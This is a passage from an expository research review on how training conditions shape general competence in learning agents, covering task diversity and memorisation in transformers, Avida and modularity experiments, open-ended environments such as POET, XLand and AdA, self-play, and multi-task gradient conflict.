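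Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. They suggest that training on varied tasks could force a network to learn an implicit world model, which could then help it with tasks it never trained on. This is plausible, partly because a table that covered every goal would be impossibly large. But a network that had memorised its training tasks could contain the information and still fail to use it on new goals. Only experiments that vary the number of training tasks can show whether a network memorises or generalises.

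The theorems also describe what selection favours without showing that selection can reach it. *Understanding Selection Theorems* says they are about what the best agents look like in a class of environments. *Selection Theorems* says that one early example "doesn't directly talk about selection" and shows only that other strategies do worse. We would expect selection to find the better strategy if other things were equal, but often they are not.

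In the grid-world experiments, training often missed a better solution that was available to the agent. The recurrent network with information on whether the actions were swapped had everything it needed for a perfect score but averaged 0.78, while a simpler network with the same information scored 1.00. The agent without memory could have scored 0.50 by always committing to one arm, but it scored 0.19 after training and often wavered at the fork. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals, since the same input called for opposite actions in different episodes.

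The same distinction applies to a claim about evolution by Richens and colleagues. They argue that if a single wrong move could kill an animal, simple navigation would require a world model, and that this requirement could explain many advanced cognitive abilities without special factors such as social complexity or an uncertain food supply. It could explain why those abilities are useful, but not why crows evolved them when most other animals that navigate did not. The ecological and social hypotheses try to explain that difference.

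The theorems are more useful for predicting failure than success. If an agent must contain an accurate model of the relevant part of the world to succeed at long goals, then becoming general is at least as hard as learning that model. Where nobody can learn it, because data are scarce or the system is too unpredictable, no training method will produce an agent that succeeds reliably.

Success in one environment also guarantees little in another, because the original theorem assumes that the probabilities never change. Imagine a machine on which a lamp and a buzzer always come on at the same moment. An agent could achieve every goal involving that machine without knowing which one triggers the other. If someone then removes the lamp, the agent cannot predict whether the buzzer will still sound. In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that adapts to enough such changes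 must have learned the causal structure as well, so coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

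## How much task variety stops a network from memorising?

A neural network that trains on a limited set of tasks may learn each one separately, like an agent with a lookup table, or it may learn a method that also works on new tasks. The outcome depends partly on *task diversity*, meaning how many tasks the network trains on and how much they differ in structure.

### The regression experiment

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem for which both the best memorising solution and the best general one can be calculated. Each task is a list w of eight hidden numbers. The network, a transformer like those behind language models, receives up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs x and an answer y, which equals w · x plus random noise. It must then predict the answer for the next set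 of inputs. Its weights don't change while it processes the examples, so it can handle a new w only by *in-context learning*, which means adapting to a task using information in the input.

The researchers drew M tasks at random before training began. The network then trained only on those M tasks, though with fresh inputs and noise every time. A memorising predictor knows all M tasks and estimates w as a weighted average of them, in which task i has a weight proportional to

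exp(−E_i / 2σ²)

Here E_i is the sum of the squared errors that task i would make on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The general predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that allows for any w but treats values near zero as more likely:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X and y contain the inputs and answers so far, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose each task has one hidden number, w. The training tasks have w = 1 and w = 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has w = 1.8. For simplicity, let every example be x = 1, y = 1.8. After one example, the memorising predictor estimates 1.34 and ridge regression estimates 1.44. After ten, ridge regression has reached 1.76, but the extra examples have moved the memorising predictor further from the right answer, to 1.00, the value of the closest training task.

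The memorising predictor has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks. Training rewards low error on those tasks, so it favours memorising however many there are. Even so, the network learned something close to ridge regression when the number of training tasks, M, was large.

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it began to beat that predictor on new tasks, while its error on the training tasks rose above the minimum. By 2^15 (32,768) training tasks, it did about as well on new tasks as ridge regression.

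Performance changed gradually with the number of tasks, but the effect of further training reversed at a threshold. When Raventós and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the training data without adding tasks, the network became less like ridge regression with 2^10 to 2^14 tasks, but more like it with 2^15 or more.

The threshold varied with the network and the problem. For a smaller network, it was between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. For a larger one, it was about 2^14 tasks when w had 8 hidden numbers, 2^15 when it had 16 and 2^16 when it had 32, or roughly 2,000 tasks per hidden number. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate.

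Here training reached a general solution even though the environment did not favour it, unlike in the earlier examples, where selection failed to reach a general solution that the environment favoured.

### Too few tasks to reveal the rule

One explanation is that a small set of tasks doesn't contain enough information about what the tasks have in common. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed a simplified model that keeps the step in which a transformer compares parts of its input, but drops most of the rest. Let κ be the number of training tasks divided by the number of hidden numbers in each task. If examples and training data are plentiful and there is almost no noise, the error on new tasks exceeds the error on training tasks by

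1 − κ when κ is below 1, and 0 when κ is above 1

in units where the answers have a variance of 1. With 100 hidden numbers, 50 tasks leave a gap of 0.5, and the gap closes at 100 tasks. The intuition is that 50 tasks can vary in at most 50 independent directions, so the model gets no information about the rest.

One task per hidden number is far fewer than 2,000. The simplified model can't fully explain the difference, because Lu and colleagues also trained a full transformer, and its gap approached zero at slightly less than one task per hidden number. The two groups also measured different things. A network can do equally well on old and new tasks after training on far fewer tasks than it takes to stop further training from pushing it towards memorising.

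The count of hidden numbers helps explain how many tasks a network needs to learn the general rule, but not why a network that could store every task wouldn't do so.

### A race between two circuits

A network may stop memorising because it runs out of room. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested this idea on a small transformer. They gave each of K random items a random label, +1 or −1. Each input contained 100 labelled items followed by an unlabelled copy of one of them. The network could either recall the label from training or copy it from the input, but only copying works for new items. The networks memorised the labels when K was below about 10,000 and copied them from the input when K was higher.

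In Nguyen and Reddy's account, one part of the network learns to memorise while another learns to copy, and the network adds their outputs together. Training improves each part only while there is error left to remove, so whichever part becomes accurate first slows the other down. Copying takes a time proportional to N, the number of items in each input. Memorising takes a time proportional to K^0.7. The threshold K* at which copying starts to win should therefore follow

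K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43

The exponent they measured was 1.41. Doubling the length of the input thus multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.7.

The memorising part of the network could have learned every item in sets of 500 to 50,000, given enough time. A lack of capacity was therefore not what stopped this network from memorising, although Nguyen and Reddy don't rule that out in other networks.

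Chance also affected the outcome near the threshold, where networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up either copying or not, with few in between. An environment near its threshold therefore produces a general learner only some of the time.

When every input contained exactly 50 labels of each kind, the threshold rose greatly, and many networks never learned to copy. With random labels, the more common label in an input is slightly more likely to be the right answer, and this weak pattern steers the network towards copying. Balancing the labels removes the pattern, so training reaches copying less often, even though copying is still just as good a solution.

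### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe training as a trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complicated it is. Their formula gives the log odds that a network behaves like the memorising predictor instead of the general one, after N steps of training:

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

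ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is than the general predictor's on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and general predictors, which the researchers estimate by compressing each predictor's code and stored data. They fit α, β and γ to the network's behaviour.

A memorising predictor has to store every task, so K_M grows with the number of tasks, while K_G does not. Early in training, N is small and complexity matters more than fit, so the network generalises. As N grows, the memorising predictor's better fit counts for more and can eventually outweigh its greater complexity. The formula worked well in three kinds of problem, including regression, where it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions.

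Setting η to zero gives the time at which memorising takes over:

N* = [ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ · ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time before the network switches from the general solution to memorising. Adding tasks also makes the two predictors more alike, which shrinks ΔL and delays the switch further. A general solution may therefore look permanent only because nobody has trained the network for long enough.

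This conflicts with the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to the general predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues object that this claim is based only on the network's distance from the general predictor. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network moved closer to both predictors over 100,000 steps, but seemed to approach the memorising one faster. With 64 tasks, it first moved towards the general predictor and then away from it.

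The evidence refutes the claim as a general rule, but it is weaker evidence that every network eventually memorises. The 256-task and 512-task runs never switched to memorising, and Wurgaft and colleagues inferred from the trend that they probably would. Those runs also used far fewer tasks than 2^15, in a somewhat different setup. Under their formula, the switch could take almost forever if the two predictors became nearly identical.

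The race and trade-off accounts are partly compatible, since a simple solution may be one that a network learns quickly. But they differ on why copying later fades. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, it fades only if training penalises large weights in the part of the network that copies. In the trade-off account, it can fade just because another solution fits better. The trade-off formula also gives one answer for each combination of task number and training steps, so it can't explain why identical setups end differently by chance.

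Experiments suggest that larger networks can need more variety to stop them memorising. In the trade-off experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening a network's internal layers made it memorise more. In the original experiment, Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their small network raised its variety threshold, though widening the bigger one made no difference.

### The match between training and test tasks

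In all these experiments, the new tasks came from the same source as the training tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the simplified model to new tasks that come from a different source.

Suppose each task is to predict house prices in a different city. The training cities differ a lot in how much buyers pay for extra floor space, but hardly at all in how much they pay for a garden. A new city where buyers pay a lot for a garden is a poor match for the training set. Letey and colleagues show that, for such mismatches, training on more tasks from the same source can increase the error on new tasks.

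Researchers derived a measure of mismatch and tested it on a two-layer transformer, where its rank correlation with the error on new tasks was 0.99. Two simpler measures did almost as well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.96, so the exact formula may matter less than the general link between mismatch and error.

Training on a different mix of tasks from the test sometimes works better. When there were few training tasks, the simplified model made smaller errors if those tasks varied mainly in the few directions that mattered most in the test. The model did better by learning those directions well than by learning many badly. The benefit faded as the number of tasks grew, and too narrow a focus made the errors larger.

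### Three kinds of variety in reinforcement learning

Procgen, a set of video games that Karl Cobbe and colleagues released in 2020, was an early test of variety in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Software generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and training on more levels narrowed the gap. But adding levels to a game mostly adds new arrangements of the same things, which is only one kind of variety.

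In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a simulated world called Banyan in which they could vary three things separately. An agent moves around a small grid, picks up objects, and combines or transforms them to make a goal object. It sees the grid and the goal but not the recipe. The rules about which objects combine never change.

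| What varies | Example | What the agent can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The walls move | The whole recipe |
| Objects | The recipe uses a red ball and a blue key instead of a green box and a grey ball | The order of the steps |
| Recipe structure | The agent must make two parts separately before joining them | Only its knowledge of how objects combine |

The researchers trained agents on one set of tasks for 100 million steps, then on a second, unfamiliar set for another 100 million. They measured the *transfer gap*, the success rate at the start of the second set minus the success rate at the end of the first. With little variety in the first set, success dropped sharply when the tasks changed. Increasing any of the three kinds of variety brought the gap close to zero, and this held for two learning algorithms.

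Training on many recipe structures in the first set also made agents do markedly better when they returned to it after training on the second set. Adding layouts or objects made no visible difference to this. Seth and colleagues explain that an agent can repeat the order of steps it learned for one recipe when the walls or objects change, but each new structure requires a new order. Varied structures therefore force the agent to learn more about how recipes work.

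In a second world, where the agent pushes itself around a flat arena, the researchers varied only the objects. With one recipe, success fell by about 0.95 at the change, and forgetting lowered success on the first set by about 0.8. With 1,000 recipes, success fell by about 0.5 at the change, and forgetting nearly disappeared. A drop of 0.5 is still large, so 1,000 recipes were not enough in this world.

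### When more variety slows later learning

Earlier projects, such as DeepMind's XLand and AdA, mostly tested agents after their weights had stopped changing. Seth and colleagues instead had agents keep learning through ten sets of tasks in a row, with 100 million steps on each set. Each set had n recipe structures and n layouts, which gives n² combinations of the longest recipes.

| n | Combinations per set | Success at the end of the tenth set |
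|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 0.81 |

With n = 16, success rose from 0.69 at the end of the first set to 0.94 at the end of the tenth. With n = 256, agents began each new set at about the level they had reached on the previous one but then hardly improved, with success of 0.79 at the end of the third set and 0.81 at the end of the tenth.

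The agents were still learning something. With n = 256, their success on the first set of tasks was 0.77 when they finished training on it and 0.93 after they had trained on the other nine. By then they did better on the first set, which they had last practised 900 million steps earlier, than on the tasks they were currently practising.

Seth and colleagues conclude that training kept improving how agents handled what all the sets had in common, at the expense of what was particular to the current set. They suggest that the features an agent learns early may bias everything it learns later, but they did not test this. Less practice could also account for some of the lower scores, because every set got the same number of steps, which averaged about 390,000 per combination with n = 16 but only about 1,500 with n = 256. However, less practice doesn't explain why success on the first set kept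 rising.

The researchers tried larger networks, a transformer, returning to earlier tasks, and replacing parts of the network that had become inactive, but none of these fixed the problem. Giving each set its own output layer also failed. It made success fall to about 0.1 at every change and removed the improvement on old tasks. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a physics simulation in which the agent must make two objects touch while keeping one of them away from a third.

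The networks were small and their worlds simple, and most of the ten-set experiments used only three runs per condition. The researchers also tested the remedies mostly one at a time, so a combination might work. But the results suggest that the best amount of variety depends on what happens after training. An agent whose weights will stay fixed benefits from starting new tasks well, while one that must keep mastering new sets of tasks may do better with less variety in each set.

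### What counts as enough variety

The training tasks must differ in the ways that later tasks will differ, and there must be enough of them for the network to learn a general method before it memorises the individual answers. The number needed depends on the complexity of the tasks, the size of the network and the length of its inputs. It also depends on how long training lasts, because a set of tasks varied enough for 100,000 steps may not be varied enough for ten million.

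The number of tasks is an especially misleading measure of variety when software generates them. From 40 starting objects, Banyan can produce about 24 billion recipes that combine eight objects in the same branching pattern. An agent could train on all of them and see only one recipe structure. It would learn more about how to make something new from 256 recipes with different structures.

It is even harder to count the tasks a language model is trained on because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks. A better test than counting is to hold out tasks that differ from the training tasks in the way that matters and see whether performance on them keeps improving as training continues.

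## What have artificial life and open-ended environments produced?

In the experiments on task variety, researchers chose the learner's tasks in advance. They can instead build a world, set rules for what gets rewarded, and let selection act. An *open-ended environment* keeps generating new tasks as learners improve, so researchers don't have to think of every task that might require general competence. Many of the earliest attempts to build such environments came from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems.

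### Programs that copy themselves

Avida is an artificial world whose organisms are computer programs. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created it in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Each program copies itself one instruction at a time, and the copy replaces a program elsewhere on a grid. Copying errors act as mutations, and programs that run faster leave more descendants. A program can earn extra processor time by correctly computing a logic function on numbers it reads in.

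In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) rewarded nine of these functions. The programming language has only one built-in logic operation, "not and", so organisms must build the other functions out of it. Performing a function multiplies an organism's speed by 2ⁿ, where n is the minimum number of times the function must use this operation. The simplest functions double the speed, while the hardest, EQU, which checks whether two 32-bit strings match at each position, multiplies it by 32. Because the rewards multiply, an organism that performs all nine functions runs about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performs none.

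Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but not perform any logic function, and evolved for roughly 16,000 generations.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

EQU had the same 32-fold reward in every row, but it evolved only when simpler functions were also rewarded. The populations in the last row tested an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded, so a lack of attempts does not explain their failure. No single simpler function was essential, because EQU still evolved in some populations whichever one or two the researchers stopped rewarding.

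Some mutations on the way to EQU reduced fitness. In one population, the mutation just before EQU disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms had this mutation, but the next mutation in their line produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared.

In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that produced it destroyed at least one function that the parent could perform. The population that the researchers traced in detail later recovered and performed all nine functions. Its members were generalists only in that their genomes encoded all nine, and none could learn a tenth during its lifetime.

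### Organisms that sense what pays

Later experiments let Avida's organisms detect which functions were currently rewarded. *Adaptive Phenotypic Plasticity Stabilizes Evolution in Fluctuating Environments* (2021) used two conditions that alternated every 15 to 20 generations. In the first, three functions each doubled an organism's speed and three others each halved it. The second condition swapped the rewards and penalties.

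| Type of organism | Speed in condition 1 | Speed in condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always performs the first three functions | 8 | 1/8 |
| Always performs all six | 1 | 1 |
| Senses the condition and performs the three that pay | 8 | 8 |

Performing everything is no better than performing nothing here, so a generalist does well only if it is plastic. Earlier work with Avida found that plasticity can evolve if the environment varies over time, reliable cues distinguish its states, each state favours different traits, and no single form does well in all of them. The first two conditions match those in the simulations by Botero and colleagues, where plasticity needed predictable change.

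The 2021 experiment tested what happens after plasticity has evolved. The researchers started new populations from organisms that already switched perfectly, then added 71 new functions, each of which always raised an organism's speed by 10%. Populations without sensors discovered more of the new functions than plastic populations did, but ended with fewer because they kept losing them.

Over 97% of these losses came with a change in one of the original six functions. When the condition switches, a mutation that breaks a newly penalised function doubles an organism's speed. If the same mutation also destroys a new function, the organism still runs about 1.8 times as fast as before, so selection keeps the mutation. Plastic organisms don't need such mutations, so their ability to handle familiar changes also let them accumulate new skills.

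### Goals that share sub-problems

The biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon studied a different kind of change, in which each new goal combines the same sub-problems in a new way. In one of their tasks, a network takes input from an artificial retina with eight pixels. At first the goal is to detect whether there are objects on both the left and the right, and later it is to detect whether there is an object on either side. Both goals require detecting objects on each side, and only the last step differs.

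Networks that evolved under such goals became *modular*, meaning that their parts formed clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between them. Networks that evolved under one fixed goal did not, and they adapted more slowly to new goals. This is probably because a network with separate detectors for left and right only has to change how it combines their outputs, while the same change can disrupt the whole of a non-modular network. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. They also found that evolution can be much faster under varying goals than under a constant one.

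Modularity can help with unfamiliar tasks too. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, simulated logic circuits and folding RNA molecules, and found that populations evolved under varying goals adapted quickly to new combinations of subgoals. The population generalises by evolving over generations, and the individuals learn nothing. This generalisation depends on the new goals being built largely from familiar parts.

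In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) questioned how much of the modularity in nature comes from changing goals, because nobody knows how often natural environments change in this way or whether they change fast enough. They proposed that pressure to limit connections also matters, since an animal has to grow, maintain and power its nerve fibres. They evolved networks on the retina task for 25,000 generations with a fixed goal. Selection favoured only performance in half of the runs, and both performance and shorter connections in the other half.

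| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that separated left from right | 0% | 56% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The networks with a connection cost also performed slightly better on the original task. Clune and colleagues searched for good networks of every kind and found perfect ones both with and without modules, so selection for performance alone does not favor modules. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that connection costs also arrange modules into hierarchies, which speeds up adaptation further.

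The two explanations are compatible, and combining varying goals with connection costs produced more modularity than either did alone. Connection costs also work when nothing changes, so a constant environment can produce adaptable networks if it penalizes complexity. Not every kind of change produces modules. In the host-parasite model in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, increased modularity did not evolve under any settings.

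### Courses that grow with their walkers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes an algorithm from Uber's AI laboratory that creates its own goals, whereas people chose the goals in all of the experiments above. The algorithm trains simulated two-legged robots to cross obstacle courses. It starts with flat ground and an untrained neural network, then repeats three steps.

1. It makes new courses by randomly altering ones that a robot can already cross, for example by raising a stump or widening a gap. It keeps a course only if a current agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial, and it gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones.
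2. It trains each agent on its own course.
3. It tries agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces the resident.

POET solved courses that direct training could not. A score of 230 counted as success, but when the researchers trained new agents directly on five of POET's courses, the best score in any run was 39.6. Agents lost 100 points for falling, so these agents learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop. The researchers also tried a more obvious curriculum that led step by step from flat ground to the target course, with the same computing budget as POET. It often worked for the easier targets but not for the harder ones.

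As with EQU, the difficulty was reaching a solution. The third step helps because a skill learned on one course can free an agent that is stuck on another. *Enhanced POET* (2020) gives the example of a robot that walks with one leg raised. This gait wastes energy, so the robot ranks last on flat ground, but it ranks first on a course with high stumps. Someone planning a direct route to the stumps would probably not include this gait.

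The original POET ran out of new challenges after about 20,000 rounds because it could vary only a few types of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* generated terrain more flexibly and counted a course as new if it changed the ranking of the agents. It was still producing new, solvable courses after 60,000 rounds, although its inventors expect any world made only of obstacle courses to run out of new ones eventually.

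Yet *Enhanced POET* reports that the agents tended to specialise in particular courses. POET lets agents learn difficult skills, but it favours a collection of specialists because each agent trains on one course at a time and gains nothing from doing well on the others. An endless supply of tasks selects for a generalist only if the same learner has to perform many of them.

### Hide-and-seek

Competing agents can also create new tasks for each other. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. The agents learned to use the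 boxes and ramps even though they received no reward for touching them.

| What the agents learned | Approximate number of games |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase, and hiders run away | From the start |
| Hiders build forts out of boxes and lock them in place | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | 380 million |
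| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

Researchers call a sequence of strategies an *automatic curriculum* when each strategy gives the other team a harder problem that nobody designed. When Baker and colleagues made the rooms where the teams competed less random, fewer of these strategies appeared.

The skills transferred poorly to five new tasks in the same kind of world. Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents on these tasks and compared them with untrained networks and with agents that had trained by exploring for novelty. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on tasks that involved remembering a location, locking boxes in an unknown order and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at counting hidden objects. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder more slowly than the untrained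 networks, even though they had built forts in millions of games.

Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned entangled skills that were hard to reuse. They also acknowledge that agents probably have no further strategies to discover in this world. After six rounds of invention, the agents were experts at one game. The POET paper had made a similar objection earlier that year, arguing that agents competing at a fixed task will never learn to write poetry or invent mathematics, however long they compete.

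### XLand and AdA

DeepMind's XLand varied the game itself. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a combination of a three-dimensional world, a goal for each player, and the other players' behaviour. Goals consist of simple relations joined by "and" and "or", such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. Hide-and-seek is just one possible game, in which one player's goal is to see the other and the other's goal is not to be seen.

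Training on a fixed mix of tasks did not work well, so the researchers kept adjusting the mix to suit what the agents could currently do. They found this particularly important compared with choosing tasks at random. They trained a population of agents at once. Each new generation started by imitating agents from the previous one, and also played with or against them.

The final agent earned some reward on every held-out task that a person could solve, though this is a low bar. It did well at hide-and-seek and capture the flag, neither of which was in its training. On some new tasks, it improved greatly after 100 million more training steps, which took about half an hour, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally useful rather than optimal for any one task. For example, it tried things until it recognised that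 it had reached its goal.

XLand agents knew the rules of the world and received a description of their goal. AdA, DeepMind's next agent, often had to discover the rules for itself. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added rules such as "if a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears", and hid some of them from the agent. This gave more than 10^40 possible tasks. In training, AdA attempted each task up to six times, for 10 to 40 seconds each time, and kept its memory between attempts. The rules stayed the same across attempts but differed between tasks, so what AdA learned in one attempt still held in the next, and no fixed behaviour could work on every task. Stephens's theory predicts that learning will evolve under these conditions.

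Most random tasks in such a space are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn from. AdA's designers tried two ways to filter them. The first compared the agent's score with that of a player that does nothing, and used a task only if the scores met certain conditions. This can remove tasks that give reward even when the agent does nothing. The second kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, and replaced the lowest-ranked one whenever a new task ranked higher.

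Regret, the gap between the best possible score on a task and the agent's score, is a better basis for choosing training tasks than failure. Suppose an agent scores 0.95 on an easy task and 0.4 on a harder one, where the best possible score on each is 1, and scores 0 on an impossible task. Its regret is 0.05, 0.6 and 0. Selecting for high regret would pick the harder but solvable task, whereas selecting for low scores would pick the impossible one. The best possible scores are unknown in practice, so AdA had to use indirect estimates of regret, for example ones based on errors in the agent's own predictions.

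With its weights fixed, AdA solved unfamiliar, hand-designed tasks and improved over a few attempts about as fast as trained human players. It experimented first, then settled on a solution and refined it. An agent with an ordinary recurrent network could not do this, so the agent needed a suitable memory as well as the right tasks. AdA's test tasks were new, but they had the same physics, controls and types of rule as its training tasks.

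### Generated worlds and self-set problems

Systems built since XLand and AdA use large pretrained models to supply the tasks or the worlds. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 publications on reinforcement learning environments and found that the field has split into two branches, one dominated by language models and the other focused on generalisation within particular domains.

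In 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues published Absolute Zero, in which a single language model sets itself programming problems and then tries to solve them. Its answers are checked by running the code. The model's reward for proposing a problem is 1 − s, where s is the share of its attempts that succeed, but it gets no reward if s is 0 or 1. Like POET's filter, this rule discards problems that are trivial or hopeless. One version, which trained only on its own programming problems, improved by about 15 percentage points on mathematics tests. This is transfer to another subject, but the model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so the new problems may mostly have taught it to use what it knew.

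In the same year, Google DeepMind combined Genie 3, which generates worlds a player can move around in from a written description, with SIMA 2, a language-model-based agent that follows instructions in video games. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in newly generated worlds and did better than its predecessor in games that neither had trained on. Much of this breadth probably came from the language model, so it is hard to say what the game environments contributed.

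In Banyan, variety helped agents start unfamiliar tasks but slowed their later learning. The agents had no pretraining, so this result is clearer evidence about the environment than one from pretrained agents would be.

### Does competition between agents produce generality?

The main argument for competition is that an opponent that improves along with the learner keeps the task at about the right difficulty. Supporters also point to biology, where predators and prey, or parasites and hosts, drive each other's evolution. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Avida's organisms face parasites that infect a host by performing a logic function the host also performs. A host can escape by switching to a function the parasite lacks, so more complex functions become valuable even if they bring in no extra resources.

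But competition can also make agents cycle through strategies without improving. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its own latest version. If that version plays rock, the agent learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Its record looks like steady progress because it beats its predecessor every time, but it returns to the same strategy every three rounds.

Self-play can also leave large gaps in what an agent can handle. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit it. The opponent eventually won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo by leading it into positions that it badly misjudged. KataGo had not met this kind of opponent in training.

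The usual solution is to train against a population of opponents instead of one. In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the agent trains against all its past versions equally. If one past version played rock and another played paper, the best response is still paper, which beats rock and draws with paper. The agent switches to scissors only once enough past versions have played paper. As the population grows, the mix of versions approaches one third of each move, which no opponent can exploit. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top level of human play at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used a more elaborate version of this idea, with a population that included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

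Population training can make an agent much harder to beat, but AlphaStar still played only StarCraft. Opponents change the strategies an agent must handle, but not the rest of the task. XLand's agents became more general while training with a population of other players, but their worlds and goals also varied, so their breadth is weak evidence that competition produces general competence. POET produced difficult new skills without opponents, and many of the tasks that taught AdA to adapt were puzzles about hidden rules, which a player can attempt alone. The evidence supports competition as a way to make one game steadily harder, but having to play many different games seems to matter more for general competence.

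## What does a multi-task agent lose to specialists?

A multi-task agent uses one network for many tasks, so a change that helps with one task can affect all the others. Like a generalist species, it may perform worse than specialists because its tasks conflict, or only because it improves more slowly at each one. Outside language models, most of the evidence comes from video games and simulated robots.

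### How tasks interfere

Each training step moves a network's weights in the direction that most improves its performance. *Gradient conflict* occurs when the best directions for two tasks partly oppose each other. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must turn left for one task and right for another from the same position.

Suppose a network has two weights. Task A improves fastest if the weights change in the direction (3, 1), and task B if they change in the direction (−2, 1). We can estimate how much a small step improves each task by multiplying the step by that task's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products.

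| Step | Direction | Improvement on A | Improvement on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on A only | (3, 1) | 10 | −5 |
| Train on B only | (−2, 1) | −5 | 5 |
| Add the two directions | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| Add them, with A's direction 10 times as long | (28, 11) | 95 | −45 |
| Remove the opposing parts, then add | (0.5, 3.5) | 5 | 2.5 |

Simply adding the directions halves A's progress and stops B's. The fourth row shows what can happen when A's rewards are much larger. A game that awards thousands of points can dominate one that awards a single point for winning, even if nobody considers it more important.

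Conflicts between tasks are worse in a small network, which has less room to keep their computations apart. Exploration causes another problem because an agent that learns by trial and error produces its own training data. Easy games yield rewards early, while hard ones may yield almost none until the agent has explored for a long time.

Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, trained one network on eight Atari games. It soon mastered Pong. On Seaquest, which requires more exploration, its performance improved at first, then collapsed at the same time that many of the network's units became inactive. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the stronger training signals from the easier games. Adding an input that identified the game made little difference.

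### Remedies

The last row of the table uses *gradient surgery*, which removes the part of each task's direction that opposes the other's. Both tasks now improve, but only half as fast as they would alone, so the method spreads the harm more evenly without eliminating it.

Researchers deal with unequal rewards by putting them on a common scale. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) divides each task's rewards by the best total the agent has achieved on it so far. Its network also predicts which of several ranges a future reward will fall into, instead of an exact number, so tasks with large rewards no longer produce much larger corrections.

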